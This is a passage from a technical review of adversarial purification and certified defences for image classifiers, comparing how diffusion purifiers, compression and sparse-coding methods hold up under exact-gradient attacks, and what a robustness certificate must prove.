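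The pull preserves content, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at about 90 percent despite the extra noise. But the ring surrounds the submitted image, which may be the attacked one. The best outer radius was between 0.4 and 1.0, and Liu and Wei measured an average attack length of 1.08 for the same budget, so the clean image may lie outside the ring. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the attack, so moving the target that way doesn't undo the attack and usually takes the target slightly farther from the clean image. In the experiments, accuracy under attack was close to zero when the pull continued to the end, because the purifier rebuilt the attack. The protection seems to come mainly from the ordinary denoising after the pull stops.

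The method's accompanying theorem offers little support. For 38 steps, it guarantees only about a 0.5 percent chance that the result lies beyond the inner edge of the ring, and only if the inner radius is below about 0.005. For the outer edge, the proof applies a bound for a single random number to the length of a random vector. In 3,072 dimensions, that length is typically about 55 times the standard deviation of one entry, so the proof doesn't establish the claimed result.

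The experimental results are better. On CIFAR-10, NADD kept 59.5 percent accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 46.8 percent for DiffPure. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, NADD kept 71.1 percent, so AutoAttack was the weaker test. Nguyen and colleagues claim a record 44.2 percent on ImageNet at 4/255, but they measured it with AutoAttack alone, so it is probably too high. They conjecture that the added noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". If so, some of the gain depends on the attacker not knowing the random numbers. They report no test with fixed random numbers and leave attacks designed for NADD to future work.

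### Purifiers trained to preserve detail

A purifier can also learn directly to produce an image close to the original. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) describes a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of an image, trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. On ImageNet, its outputs had a structural similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.73 for DiffPure. The paper's signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical error per value of about 5/255 for the autoencoder and about 14/255 for DiffPure. Even the autoencoder's error is slightly more than an attack of 4/255 can cause.

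Preserving detail can help classification. When Chen and Lu changed the colours of ImageNet pictures, diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as their autoencoder. Nie and colleagues had already named sensitivity to colour as a limitation of DiffPure. A diffusion model pulls unusual images towards those in its training data, even when the classifier could have classified the originals correctly.

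But these experiments don't show that bringing an image closer to the clean one protects against an informed attacker. The autoencoder kept 73.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of 4/255, but the attacks were static. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it did better on attacked images (76.2 percent) than on clean ones (73.7 percent), which suggests that it had partly learned to undo the kind of attack used in training. Nothing about the purification is hidden, so an attacker could run gradient descent through the autoencoder, as Athalye and Carlini did with the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. Chen and Lu report no such attack.

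## How much protection do purifiers keep under the strongest tests?

Diffusion purifiers give some protection when the attacker computes gradients correctly, but far less than early tests suggested. Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that DiffPure kept 70.64 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per value. Better attacks have since reduced that accuracy to between 41 and 48 percent. It falls below 25 percent if the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers, or if one error in ten purifications of an image counts as a successful attack.

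### What the attacker knows

Three of the tests of DiffPure at this budget gave robust accuracies of 70.64, 46.8 and 16.8 percent. In all three, the attacker knows the classifier, the diffusion model and the denoising procedure. The attackers differ in how good their gradients are and in whether they know the random numbers DiffPure uses.

Nie and colleagues tested an attacker who used an approximate gradient and did not know the random numbers. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim gave the attacker the same knowledge but a better gradient, computed through a purifier with fewer denoising steps, and accuracy fell to 46.8 percent. Both accuracy figures are upper bounds for an attacker who can't predict the random numbers, and the newer one replaces the older because it is lower.

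The 16.8 percent that *PurSAMERE* quotes comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* by Yiming Liu and colleagues (2025). In that paper's test, the attacker also knows the random numbers, so the purifier becomes a fixed function and the attacker needs only a change that works on that one function. A defender who draws fresh random numbers for every image never faces such an attacker, so the two figures measure different things, and the lower one doesn't mean that 46.8 percent was too high.

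### Why the early gradients were weak

Memory was the main obstacle to computing exact gradients through a purifier. DiffPure denoises an image in about 100 steps, and each step runs a large network. Standard software stores the internal results of every run until the backward calculation needs them, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) tried this on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps, and the graphics card ran out of memory after 150, even with a single small image.

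Nie and colleagues avoided storing the purifier's steps by using the adjoint method, which starts from the final image and solves a second equation backwards to recover the path and the gradient together. The recovered path differs slightly from the one the purifier took, so the gradient is only approximate. Du and colleagues repeated this attack on 100 images and measured accuracy on fresh purifications. The attack lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points, from 93.33 to 88.33 percent.

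Gradient checkpointing gives exact gradients by trading memory for time:

1. Run the purifier. After each step, save the image and the random noise used, and discard the network's internal results.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient g at the final image.
3. Load the image from before the last step and rerun that one step with the same noise. Multiply g by the transpose of the step's matrix of derivatives.
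4. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the input.

The result is J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ…J_Tᵀg, where J₁ to J_T are the derivative matrices of the T steps. This equals the earlier Jᵀg because J is the product of these matrices. The computer stores the internal results of only one step at a time, and each saved CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 numbers. Each step runs twice, which roughly doubles the time compared with ordinary exact gradients. The attack still took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method on the same hardware.

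Checkpointing is also easy to get wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in all the earlier implementations it examined. One fault came from a widely used software library that rounds the times at which the purifier calls its network, so the backward calculation could call the network at slightly different times from the forward one. Other evaluations averaged over too few random draws.

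The largest error they report concerns MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to guide the denoising. The gradient must pass through this guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software leaves out by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient and reported 92.67 percent accuracy. With the second derivatives included, accuracy fell to 25.78 percent, even though the defender now took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

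### Scores with exact gradients

Du and colleagues attacked three purifiers on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. Two use diffusion models, one the score-based model behind DiffPure and the other a DDPM, which denoises in discrete steps. The third takes 1,500 noisy steps to lower the image's value under an energy function, a network trained to give low values to natural images. The table gives accuracy in percent for changes of up to 8/255. The first three columns use one random purification per image, and the last averages the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications.

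| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient | Exact gradient, 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 89.00 | 80.39 | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| DDPM | 85.69 | 70.98 | 40.20 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based | 72.16 | 44.14 | 7.84 | 6.08 |

All the attacks averaged gradients over 20 random draws. The BPDA attack used a fixed step size and the exact attack used an adaptive one. This difference explains little of the gap, because exact attacks with a fixed step size gave results within about two points of those in the table. Replacing the purifier's gradient with the identity made the score-based model look almost twice as robust as it was.

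The energy-based purifier lost nearly all its accuracy, although its designers had reported 54.90 percent under BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained its network with smoother units, because the original's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and give the attacker no useful information. The two versions scored similarly under BPDA, so the retraining probably didn't make the purifier much weaker.

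Du and colleagues present their attack as the strongest so far, but its lead on DiffPure is small. *ADBM* (2024) had already used checkpointing and reports 45.83 percent for one way of running the denoising steps and 41.21 percent for another. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05 percent with only ten attack steps. With 510 images, a score of 45.69 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way, so these results mostly agree, and their agreement is better evidence than any single score.

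### Luck in the scoring

A random purifier can lead to different labels for the same image on different runs. If the label is right in seven runs out of ten, a test that purifies each attacked image once records a success or a failure by chance. Du and colleagues ran the same test three times on 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48.3 to 58.3 percent with one purification per image, and from 55.0 to 58.3 percent with 50.

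Averaging over many purifications removes the effect of chance, but it doesn't always help the defender, because it moves each image towards the label that most runs give. Under the 8/255 attack, many images are misclassified in most runs, and averaging makes those errors consistent. This is why the last column of the table is lower than the one before it. Under a weaker attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, most runs were still correct, so averaging raised the score-based model's accuracy from 70.00 to 77.65 percent.

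Randomness in the purifier can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose an attack has no effect, but the classifier mislabels the purified image in 3 percent of runs anyway. If the tester checks the label after each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first error, the attack will appear to succeed about 95 percent of the time. The saved image would usually get the right label if it were purified and classified again.

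Du and colleagues found this kind of effect when they re-scored *DiffAttack* (2023), whose attack includes a penalty that pushes the intermediate images off their normal path. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88 percent accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues purified the attacked images again, accuracy was 55.49 percent with one run per image and 61.57 percent with 50.

### Submitting the same image again

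An attacker who needs only one success can exploit a purifier's randomness by trying repeatedly. If an attacked image fools the defence with probability p in each independent run, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. At p = 0.2, the defence would usually pass a single test, but an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 89 percent of the time.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured this risk by purifying each image ten times. With DiffPure and no attack, the classifier labelled images correctly in 90.98 percent of runs, but only 76.56 percent of images were labelled correctly in all ten. Under attack, 42.54 percent of runs were correct, and 22.66 percent of images were labelled correctly every time.

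Wang and colleagues' attack also averages gradients differently. EOT weights every random draw equally, which works well if one change to the input can fool most of them. But draws may have different weak points, and then their gradients partly cancel. Wang and colleagues estimate which draws a single change could fool together and give those draws more weight. To save time, they combine the classifier's gradients for ten draws and pass the result back through one representative purification. With plain averaging, the same number of steps left average accuracy at 52.73 percent, about ten points higher than with their weighted averaging.

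Kassis and colleagues doubt that this weighting is necessary. They reran several attacks with their corrected gradients on 256 images. The table gives the percentages of images that DiffPure got right in all ten purifications and by majority vote.

| Attack on DiffPure | Correct in all ten | Correct by majority |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| Standard attack, exact gradient | 17.19 | 39.45 |
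| *DiffAttack*, exact gradient | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| *DiffHammer*, exact gradient | 10.16 | 38.28 |

Under majority voting, the weighting changed the result by only three images, and on a second purifier it did worse than the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues also attribute the differences in the first column to chance, but the gap between 17.19 and 10.16 percent is 18 images, which is harder to explain that way. Selective weighting may help an attacker who needs only one successful run, even if it doesn't help against a majority vote.

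The figures for ten purifications overstate what an attacker could do in ten attempts, because both studies checked for errors throughout the search and counted any error as a success. In the tests by Kassis and colleagues, an image could be purified ten times at each of 100 attack steps, or 1,000 times in all. If each purification had a 0.5 percent chance of failing, ten attempts would produce an error about 5 percent of the time, and 1,000 almost always would. The low figures therefore apply to an attacker who can keep trying. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam filters often allow this because they don't keep a record of earlier submissions, whereas a login system can block someone after a few failures.

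### Majority votes

The obvious defense against resubmission is voting, where the defender purifies the image several times, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. This removes most of the benefit of resubmission, because the attacker has to fool more than half of the runs at once. However, using ten copies takes ten times as much computing, and the vote lacks the guarantee that randomized smoothing gives for its votes.

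DiffPure's accuracy of 39.45 percent under voting is more than twice its accuracy when every run has to be right. It is close to the 42.75 percent that Du and colleagues measured with 50 purifications of each finished attack image, although the classifiers differed. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, one common classifier was 29.69 percent accurate with voting over eight copies, compared with 77.02 percent on clean images.

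Kassis and colleagues then looked for changes that would still fool the classifier after the vote. They reasoned that the purifier's noise can hide sharp changes to single pixels, but that a smooth change across neighbouring pixels affects most runs in the same way. Their attack passes the image through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the attacker can tune the weights separately for every pixel. The attack limits the change using LPIPS, which measures visual difference by comparing a network's internal responses to two images.

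DiffPure kept 2.73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 3.13 percent with another, even with a vote over 128 purifications. It kept none on ImageNet. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the LPIPS limit may allow larger changes to individual pixels than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that their limit keeps the changes invisible. The result still matters to a defender, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within an L-infinity limit. It also fits the evidence that denoising preserves broad, natural-looking changes better than fine noise.

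They explain the failures with a theorem that an attacker who follows the exact gradient steers the denoising network itself, so that the purifier produces an image the classifier gets wrong. A purifier therefore doesn't always return its input to the set of natural images. The theorem applies to any purifier with a usable gradient, but it doesn't establish how far the attacker can steer the output within a given budget, which only the experiments measure.

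### A purifier without randomness

*PurSAMERE* reports the best scores of any purifier discussed here. Its purifier uses no random numbers, so one test per image is enough and an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again.

The method adds noise to an image and uses a network to estimate that noise. The average error of the estimate tends to be small near peaks in the distribution of natural images, where the classifier should be more reliable. The purifier starts at the submitted image and searches within an L2 distance of 3 for a point where the error is small. At each of its 232 steps, it also checks a nearby point where the error is larger, which steers it away from narrow dips in the error that exist only because the network is imperfect. The noise samples are the same every time, and the attacker knows them.

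The classifier, trained on both ordinary and purified images, got 84.6 percent of 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images right. Under attack, its accuracy was 67.9 percent for the usual 8/255 budget, 63.9 percent for an L2 budget of 1, and 66.9 percent for an L1 budget of 12, which limits the total size of all changes. These three accuracies average 66.23 percent. A single defence that works this well against three kinds of attack would be an advance.

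However, the attacks used BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier's gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that BPDA assumes the purifier brings attacked images close to clean ones. This may not hold for a purifier that can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of 3, since an 8/255 attack can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.7. Running the attack for 200 steps doesn't correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

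The energy-based purifier is a worrying precedent for PurSAMERE. Both move the image step by step along the gradient of a learned function, and the energy-based purifier's accuracy fell from 44.14 percent under BPDA to about 8 percent with exact gradients. *PurSAMERE* justifies using BPDA by arguing that clipping and repeated optimization make the purifier hard to differentiate. Bafna and colleagues believed something similar about their recovery map and were wrong. Checkpointing has already handled 1,500 steps of this kind, so an attack with exact gradients should be feasible on PurSAMERE's 232 steps.

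The comparison with DiffPure is also uneven because DiffPure faced a stronger attack. *PurSAMERE* lists an average of 49.1 percent for DiffPure over the same three kinds of budget and labels the attack as BPDA, but the figure comes from the *ADBM* study, whose attack used full gradients. This difference may explain some or all of PurSAMERE's 17-point lead. Until someone runs an exact attack on PurSAMERE, its 66.23 percent is an upper bound that could be far too high.

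### Compression that invents detail

The other hopeful result comes from learned image compression. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared models that try to reproduce each image accurately with models that also try to make the output look like a real photograph. A realistic model may discard the texture of a tree's leaves and then invent new leaves. The table gives the percent accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet.

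| Compression model | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 | Changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30 | 8.60 | 4.10 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50 | 21.18 | 7.98 |
| JPEG | 5.19 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Realism helped in every comparison. These models are deterministic, so their scores don't depend on random draws. The attacks were also more varied than usual. Räber and colleagues used the model's own gradient and, in case it was misleading, trained a second network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradient too. They took further gradients from versions of the model with a different realism setting.

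But "resistant" here means about a fifth of images are still classified correctly at 8/255. Most of the attacks ran for only ten steps, and MRIC was tested only against the direct gradient attack, so longer attacks might lower the scores further.

It is also unclear why realism helps. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic outputs stay within the range of images that the classifier knows, and that the invented detail obscures the attack. But a model that invents texture may instead help by passing on less of the attacker's change. In Liu and Wei's tests of diffusion purifiers, passing on less of the change mattered more than matching natural images. The comparison between low and high realism doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

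### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarially trained classifiers do better than DiffPure at the budget they train for. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wang and colleagues report robust accuracy of 53.1 percent for TRADES (2019) and 60.0 percent for AWP (2020), both without a purifier. DiffPure's best-supported figure is in the forties, even when the attacker gets only one attempt. Newer adversarially trained classifiers score higher than these two, so this comparison favors purification. An ordinary trained classifier also gives the same answer every time and needs no secret random numbers.

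Combining the two defences did not make the classifier more robust than it was alone. With DiffPure in front of the AWP classifier, average accuracy under the strongest attack was 51.75 percent, and only about 35 percent of images were classified correctly after every one of the ten purifications. Two other purifiers also failed to raise average accuracy above that of either classifier alone. Some weaker attacks suggested an improvement; for example, one purifier appeared to raise AWP's accuracy from 60.0 to 69.37 percent, but BPDA reduced it to 56.87 percent. ME-Net had shown the same pattern.

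Purification still has one practical advantage, because the defender doesn't have to choose an attack to train against. Adversarial training often fails against kinds of change it didn't include, and the smooth attack by Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78 percent. If *PurSAMERE* kept its 67.9 percent accuracy against attacks using exact gradients, it would beat both of the trained classifiers above at their own budget, but no purifier tested with exact gradients has come close to that accuracy.

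All these results concern images, and Wang and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. The scores don't apply to purifiers for text, where an attacker swaps words or characters and can't take small steps along a gradient.

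## What would a certificate for a recovery defence have to prove?

The simplest certificate for a recovery defence shows that the recovery error is smaller than the classifier's robust radius, but a valid proof needs more than these two quantities. The sparse Fourier defence lacks several parts of such a proof, though some related methods do guarantee the label.

### What the proof must cover

A gap in any of these seven requirements leaves the label without a guarantee:

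1. The error bound must hold for every permitted change, including changes that switch which coefficients R keeps. An analysis that assumes a fixed selection misses these, even though a tiny change that swaps two coefficients can cause a large recovery error.
2. The bound needs explicit constants. "A constant times √(kt/n)" describes how the error scales, but nobody can compare it with a robust radius without knowing the constant.
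3. The defender must be able to check the sparsity assumption for the image at hand. Even if most images in a collection are nearly sparse, an attacker can pick one that isn't.
4. The classifier must give the same label to every reconstruction that R could output. Trying a sample of them can miss the one that an attacker would find.
5. If the defence makes random choices, the proof must cover all of them or state the probability that the label holds.
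6. The permitted changes must preserve the true label. Suppose that changing 25 pixels turns a 3 into an image that people read as an 8. Changing only 13 of those pixels gives an image within 13 pixels of both, so no classifier can label both correctly and have a 13-pixel certificate for each.
7. The proof must describe the program that runs, with its rounding errors and its exact preprocessing.

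### Clean images and received inputs

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. If it is 60 percent, the system will classify at least about 60 percent of similar images correctly under any permitted attack. Users can compare systems by this figure, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular image is among the 60 percent.

A deployed system receives an input y, and nobody knows the clean original. A certificate for y proves that every input within some distance r of y gets the same label as y. If the attacker moved the original by at most r, the original is one of those inputs, so the attack didn't change the system's label, although that label may be wrong.

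The user also has to assume that the attacker stayed within r. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues exploit this assumption by searching for a larger change that is still hard to see and that moves the image into a region where nearly all its neighbours get the same wrong label. The system then issues a certificate for that label. Vo and colleagues stress that the certificate is valid, because no small change to the received image would alter the label. A large certified radius is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct.

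Received inputs pose a further difficulty for recovery defences, because the error bound depends on the tail of the clean image and the defender sees only the received image y. The defender can still use y to limit the length of the clean tail. This length is the distance from an image to the nearest image with at most k nonzero coefficients, so moving an image by a distance d changes it by at most d. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing t pixels moves an image by at most √t, so the clean tail is at most √t longer than the tail of y. For 15 pixels, this adds 3.9 to the limit on the tail, which the error bound then multiplies by its constant.

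### How far the sparse Fourier defence gets

| Requirement | What the sparse Fourier defence has |
|---|---|
| Every permitted change | A bound for every t-pixel change, but only on images large enough for the theorem |
| Explicit constants | None in the theorem, though the proof contains them |
| Checkable sparsity | Yes for a clean test image, and only a looser bound for a received one |
| Every reconstruction | No bound on the classifier |
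| Randomness | The theorem holds for any starting point |
| True label | Not preserved at the largest budgets tested, up to 55 pixels |
| Program as run | Exact arithmetic only |

The constants are the easiest part to supply. The calculations below follow the proof by Bafna and colleagues but are not theirs, and they assume a Fourier transform with entries of size 1/√n. After enough rounds, the recovery error is at most 4‖tail‖. If the algorithm also keeps the same coefficients as the target, the error is at most

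4 · √(2kt/n) · ‖tail‖,

which is no more than 0.36‖tail‖ on any image that meets the proof's size condition.

The first bound is too loose to certify many images, whichever classifier is used. Suppose two images of length 1 have different labels, and compression removes 6 percent of the energy of each. Each tail then has length 0.245, and the bound is 0.98. To certify both images, the classifier must give a single label to everything within 0.98 of each compressed image. These two regions cannot overlap, so the compressed images must be at least 1.96 apart. But each has length 0.97, so they can be at most 1.94 apart.

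The second bound is 0.088 for the same images, and a classifier might tolerate an error that small. Limiting the classifier's Lipschitz constant during training is one way to make it tolerant enough. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a margin above √2 × 0.088 ≈ 0.12 is enough to keep the prediction the same. The limit can reduce accuracy, because it makes it harder to give nearby images of different classes widely separated scores.

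To use the second bound, the defender has to prove that no attack within the budget can change which coefficients are selected. By the end of the algorithm, an attack can shift each coefficient by at most 4√(2t/n)‖tail‖, so the selection cannot change if the k-th largest coefficient of the clean image exceeds the next largest by more than twice that amount. Anyone can check this on a clean image, and one check covers every attack within the budget.

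Few images are likely to pass the test. With k = 40, t = 15 and n = 150,000, the gap between the 40th and 41st coefficients must be at least 11 percent of the tail's length. If the coefficients shrink smoothly, with the i-th proportional to 1/i, the gap is only 0.4 percent.

Basis pursuit avoids this selection step. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) proves a guarantee for basis pursuit against L0 changes, but that guarantee still covers only the reconstruction, not the classifier's prediction.

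For large images, Bafna and colleagues suggest running the algorithm on separate blocks, as JPEG does. This makes the size condition harder to meet. An 8 by 8 block has 64 pixels, which is too few even with one coefficient and one changed pixel. The smallest square block that can meet the condition is 16 by 16.

### Bounding the whole calculation

A defender can also skip the recovery theorem and bound the recovery computation directly. Iterative hard thresholding runs a fixed number of rounds, each made up of linear steps and two selections, so a verifier can treat the rounds as extra layers in front of the classifier and compute bounds on the final margin.

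The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which gives each number a lower and an upper bound and updates both at every step. Suppose a reconstruction has two values, z₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and z₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The logit for class A, z₁ + z₂, lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the logit for class B, z₁ − z₂ + 0.7, lies between 1.0 and 1.4. These ranges overlap, so the method can't prove that A's logit is always higher.

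But A always wins. The margin is (z₁ + z₂) − (z₁ − z₂ + 0.7) = 2z₂ − 0.7, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval propagation failed to show this because it treated the two logits as unrelated, although both depend on z₁. Affine methods such as CROWN use formulas in the inputs instead of plain ranges, so shared terms can cancel. When a unit's output could be either zero or positive, they enclose it between two straight lines, which again loosens the bound.

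Plain intervals work badly for the sparse Fourier defence because it transforms the image back and forth. On a 28 by 28 image, a cosine transform followed by its inverse returns the image exactly but makes the intervals about 500 times wider. Affine bounds avoid this widening, but they must still account for the defence keeping only the k largest coefficients. If a coefficient might or might not be among them, the bounds must include both its full value and zero. With 15 changed pixels, each coefficient can shift by up to 1.07 in the first round alone, so it may be uncertain whether many of them are kept.

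The L0 budget causes another problem. An attacker may change any 15 pixels, but if each pixel gets its own range, the ranges have to allow for all 784 pixels changing at once. Checking each set of 15 positions separately would avoid this, but there are about 10³¹ such sets.

### Proving facts about the program that runs

Even a tight bound may not apply to the program in use, because developers usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change its behaviour. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework built in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. TorchLean stores the network as a graph of basic operations and uses that same graph to run it, compute gradients and derive bounds. It supports both interval and affine bounds. Outside software may propose a certificate,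 but Lean checks it against the graph.

For a recovery defence, writing R into the same graph as f would let the verifier bound the final margin of f(R(·)), so a proof couldn't accidentally cover the classifier with a different version of the preprocessing. George and colleagues list preprocessing mismatches among the ordinary bugs that can make a certificate apply to the wrong calculation. Their framework treats fast graphics-card routines as external code, so a proof about the graph still assumes that those routines compute what they should.

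A certificate must address rounding separately. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who used numerical error in 2020 to refute claims of robustness, and Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a method can be sound for exact real numbers and still fail for the network as it actually runs.

The danger is greater for a recovery map that selects coefficients. Suppose the 40th and 41st largest coefficients are both about 1 and differ by less than the rounding error. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order may keep different coefficients, and their reconstructions will then be about 1.4 apart. To rule this out, the proof has to include the rounding error in the gap it requires between the coefficients. For the rest of the calculation, the verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

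### A classifier that reads the sparse code

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove a guarantee that does reach the label. Their system doesn't rebuild the image. It describes the input x as a combination of learned patterns, called atoms, and a linear classifier reads the coefficients. The atoms have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix D. The encoder chooses the coefficients z that minimise

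½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero coefficients.

An atom can have a nonzero coefficient only if its overlap with the unexplained part of the input, x − Dz, reaches λ in absolute value. All but s of the atoms fall short of this threshold by at least τ, the encoder gap.

Now suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance of at most ν. Sulam and colleagues prove that Dz also moves by at most ν, so the unexplained part moves by at most 2ν. Since each atom has length 1, no overlap changes by more than 2ν. If τ is larger than 2ν, the unused atoms therefore stay unused. Hard selection of the k largest coefficients lacks this stability.

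The coefficients can then move by at most ν/√(1 − η), where η is the restricted isometry constant of D for s atoms. The label cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min{τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c}.

Here ρ is the margin between the two highest class scores, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Computing η exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with a larger number that they calculate from the overlaps between atoms. They try different values of s and keep the one that gives the largest radius.

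With invented values of τ = 0.16, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.36 and c = 4, the two limits are 0.08 and 0.1, so the certificate covers every change of length up to 0.08. It holds even if the encoder removes none of the attack and the coefficients move slightly farther than the input did.

Sulam and colleagues tested the certificate on 200 MNIST digits with 256 atoms. Its certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, and it is deterministic and needs only one pass. But its certified radius cannot exceed λ/2, which was 0.1 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other, on a scale where images have length at most 1. Increasing λ raises this limit but gives the classifier a simpler description of the image, which can reduce accuracy.

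Every quantity in the condition can be computed for a received input as well as a clean one. The certificate therefore meets most of the seven requirements, at least for small L2 changes. The main omission is that the proof concerns the exact minimiser, while a real solver stops slightly short of it.

### Recovering the class instead of the image

A defence may not need an accurate reconstruction if it can identify the class directly. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, assume that images of each class lie in their own low-dimensional subspace, spanned by training images, and that the attack is a combination of stored attacks on training images, grouped by class and by type of attack. The method tries to explain the received image as a combination of training images plus a combination of stored attacks. It minimises the sum of the lengths of the groups'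 coefficient vectors, which favours explanations that use few groups.

The method recovers the correct class and attack type for every input in the model if and only if the correct groups can always represent the input with a lower objective value than the wrong ones. Thaker and colleagues also derive a sufficient geometric condition, which is that the images and attacks in the correct groups cover their own subspace well and those in the other groups point in sufficiently different directions. The method only has to identify the correct groups, so it can be right without finding the exact coefficients.

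The weak point is the assumption that the attack is a combination of stored attacks. Thaker and colleagues justify it for networks that are linear within separate regions of the input space. Within a region, the gradients at all inputs lie in one small subspace, so gradients at training images may be enough to reproduce the gradient at a new image if the region contains suitable training images. But an L-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient value, which can take it out of the subspace. More importantly, an attacker who knows the defence can choose a change that no combination of stored attacks reproduces, and the theorem doesn't cover such a change, even if it is tiny.

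In experiments, the method works well on attacks of the expected kind. On face images taken under varied lighting, which fit the subspace assumption, average accuracy under three attacks rose from 24.3 percent for the network alone to 96.3 percent with the method. On MNIST, it rose from 28.7 to 82.8 percent. These are accuracies under particular attacks. Thaker and colleagues say their method is not primarily a defence.

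### What the data must look like

Whether any classifier can be certified on most images depends on the data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that nearly all its images lie in a tiny part of the input space. If a classifier has error rate δ under L2 changes of length up to ε, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

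A robust image must lie inside its class's region, at least ε from the edge, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. If the radius of a 784-dimensional ball shrinks from 1 to 0.9, only about one part in 10³⁶ of its volume remains.

Concentration alone isn't enough, since two classes could concentrate in the same place. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class also rarely produces images within 2ε of the sets where the other classes concentrate. Their result doesn't provide a way to find the classifier.

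Images with only 40 nonzero coefficients out of 784 occupy zero volume in the full space, so sparsity supplies the first property. It doesn't show that the classes are far enough apart, because a 3 and an 8 may use the same 40 coefficients and differ only in their values.

Pal and colleagues get separation by assuming, like Thaker and colleagues, that each class lies near its own subspace. Their classifier rebuilds the input from a few training images and returns the most common label among them. They prove that the classifier uses the same training images throughout a flat-sided region around the input, so the label is constant there. The region can extend without limit in some directions. For example, adding any positive multiple of the training images used leaves the label unchanged. The stability proof also holds for data that don't fit the subspaces, although the label may then be wrong.

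On MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1, the certified accuracy of randomized smoothing fell below 10 percent, the level of random guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. Pal and colleagues then attacked the smoothed classifier using only changes that their method certifies cannot alter their own classifier's labels. At a length of about 0.4, these attacks also pushed the smoothed classifier's actual accuracy below 10 percent.

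This comparison favours Pal and colleagues' method, because the attacks stayed inside its certified regions. Randomized smoothing also certifies some changes that their method does not. To cover every change up to a given length, a certified region must extend that far in all directions, and a region that is unlimited in one direction may be narrow in another. Pal and colleagues therefore also applied randomized smoothing to their own classifier to get an L2 certificate.

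## How does smoothing certify a classifier with a denoiser in front?

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. The winning label's share of the votes gives a radius within which no attack can change the result. The proof makes no assumptions about what happens to the copies after the noise is added, so a defender can denoise them before classifying them without having to bound the recovery error. A bad denoiser can lower the winning label's share and shrink the radius, but the certificate is still valid.

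### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard form of the guarantee. Take a classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image. Suppose that this label has probability p, and count all the others as a single rival. Then g gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of

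R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

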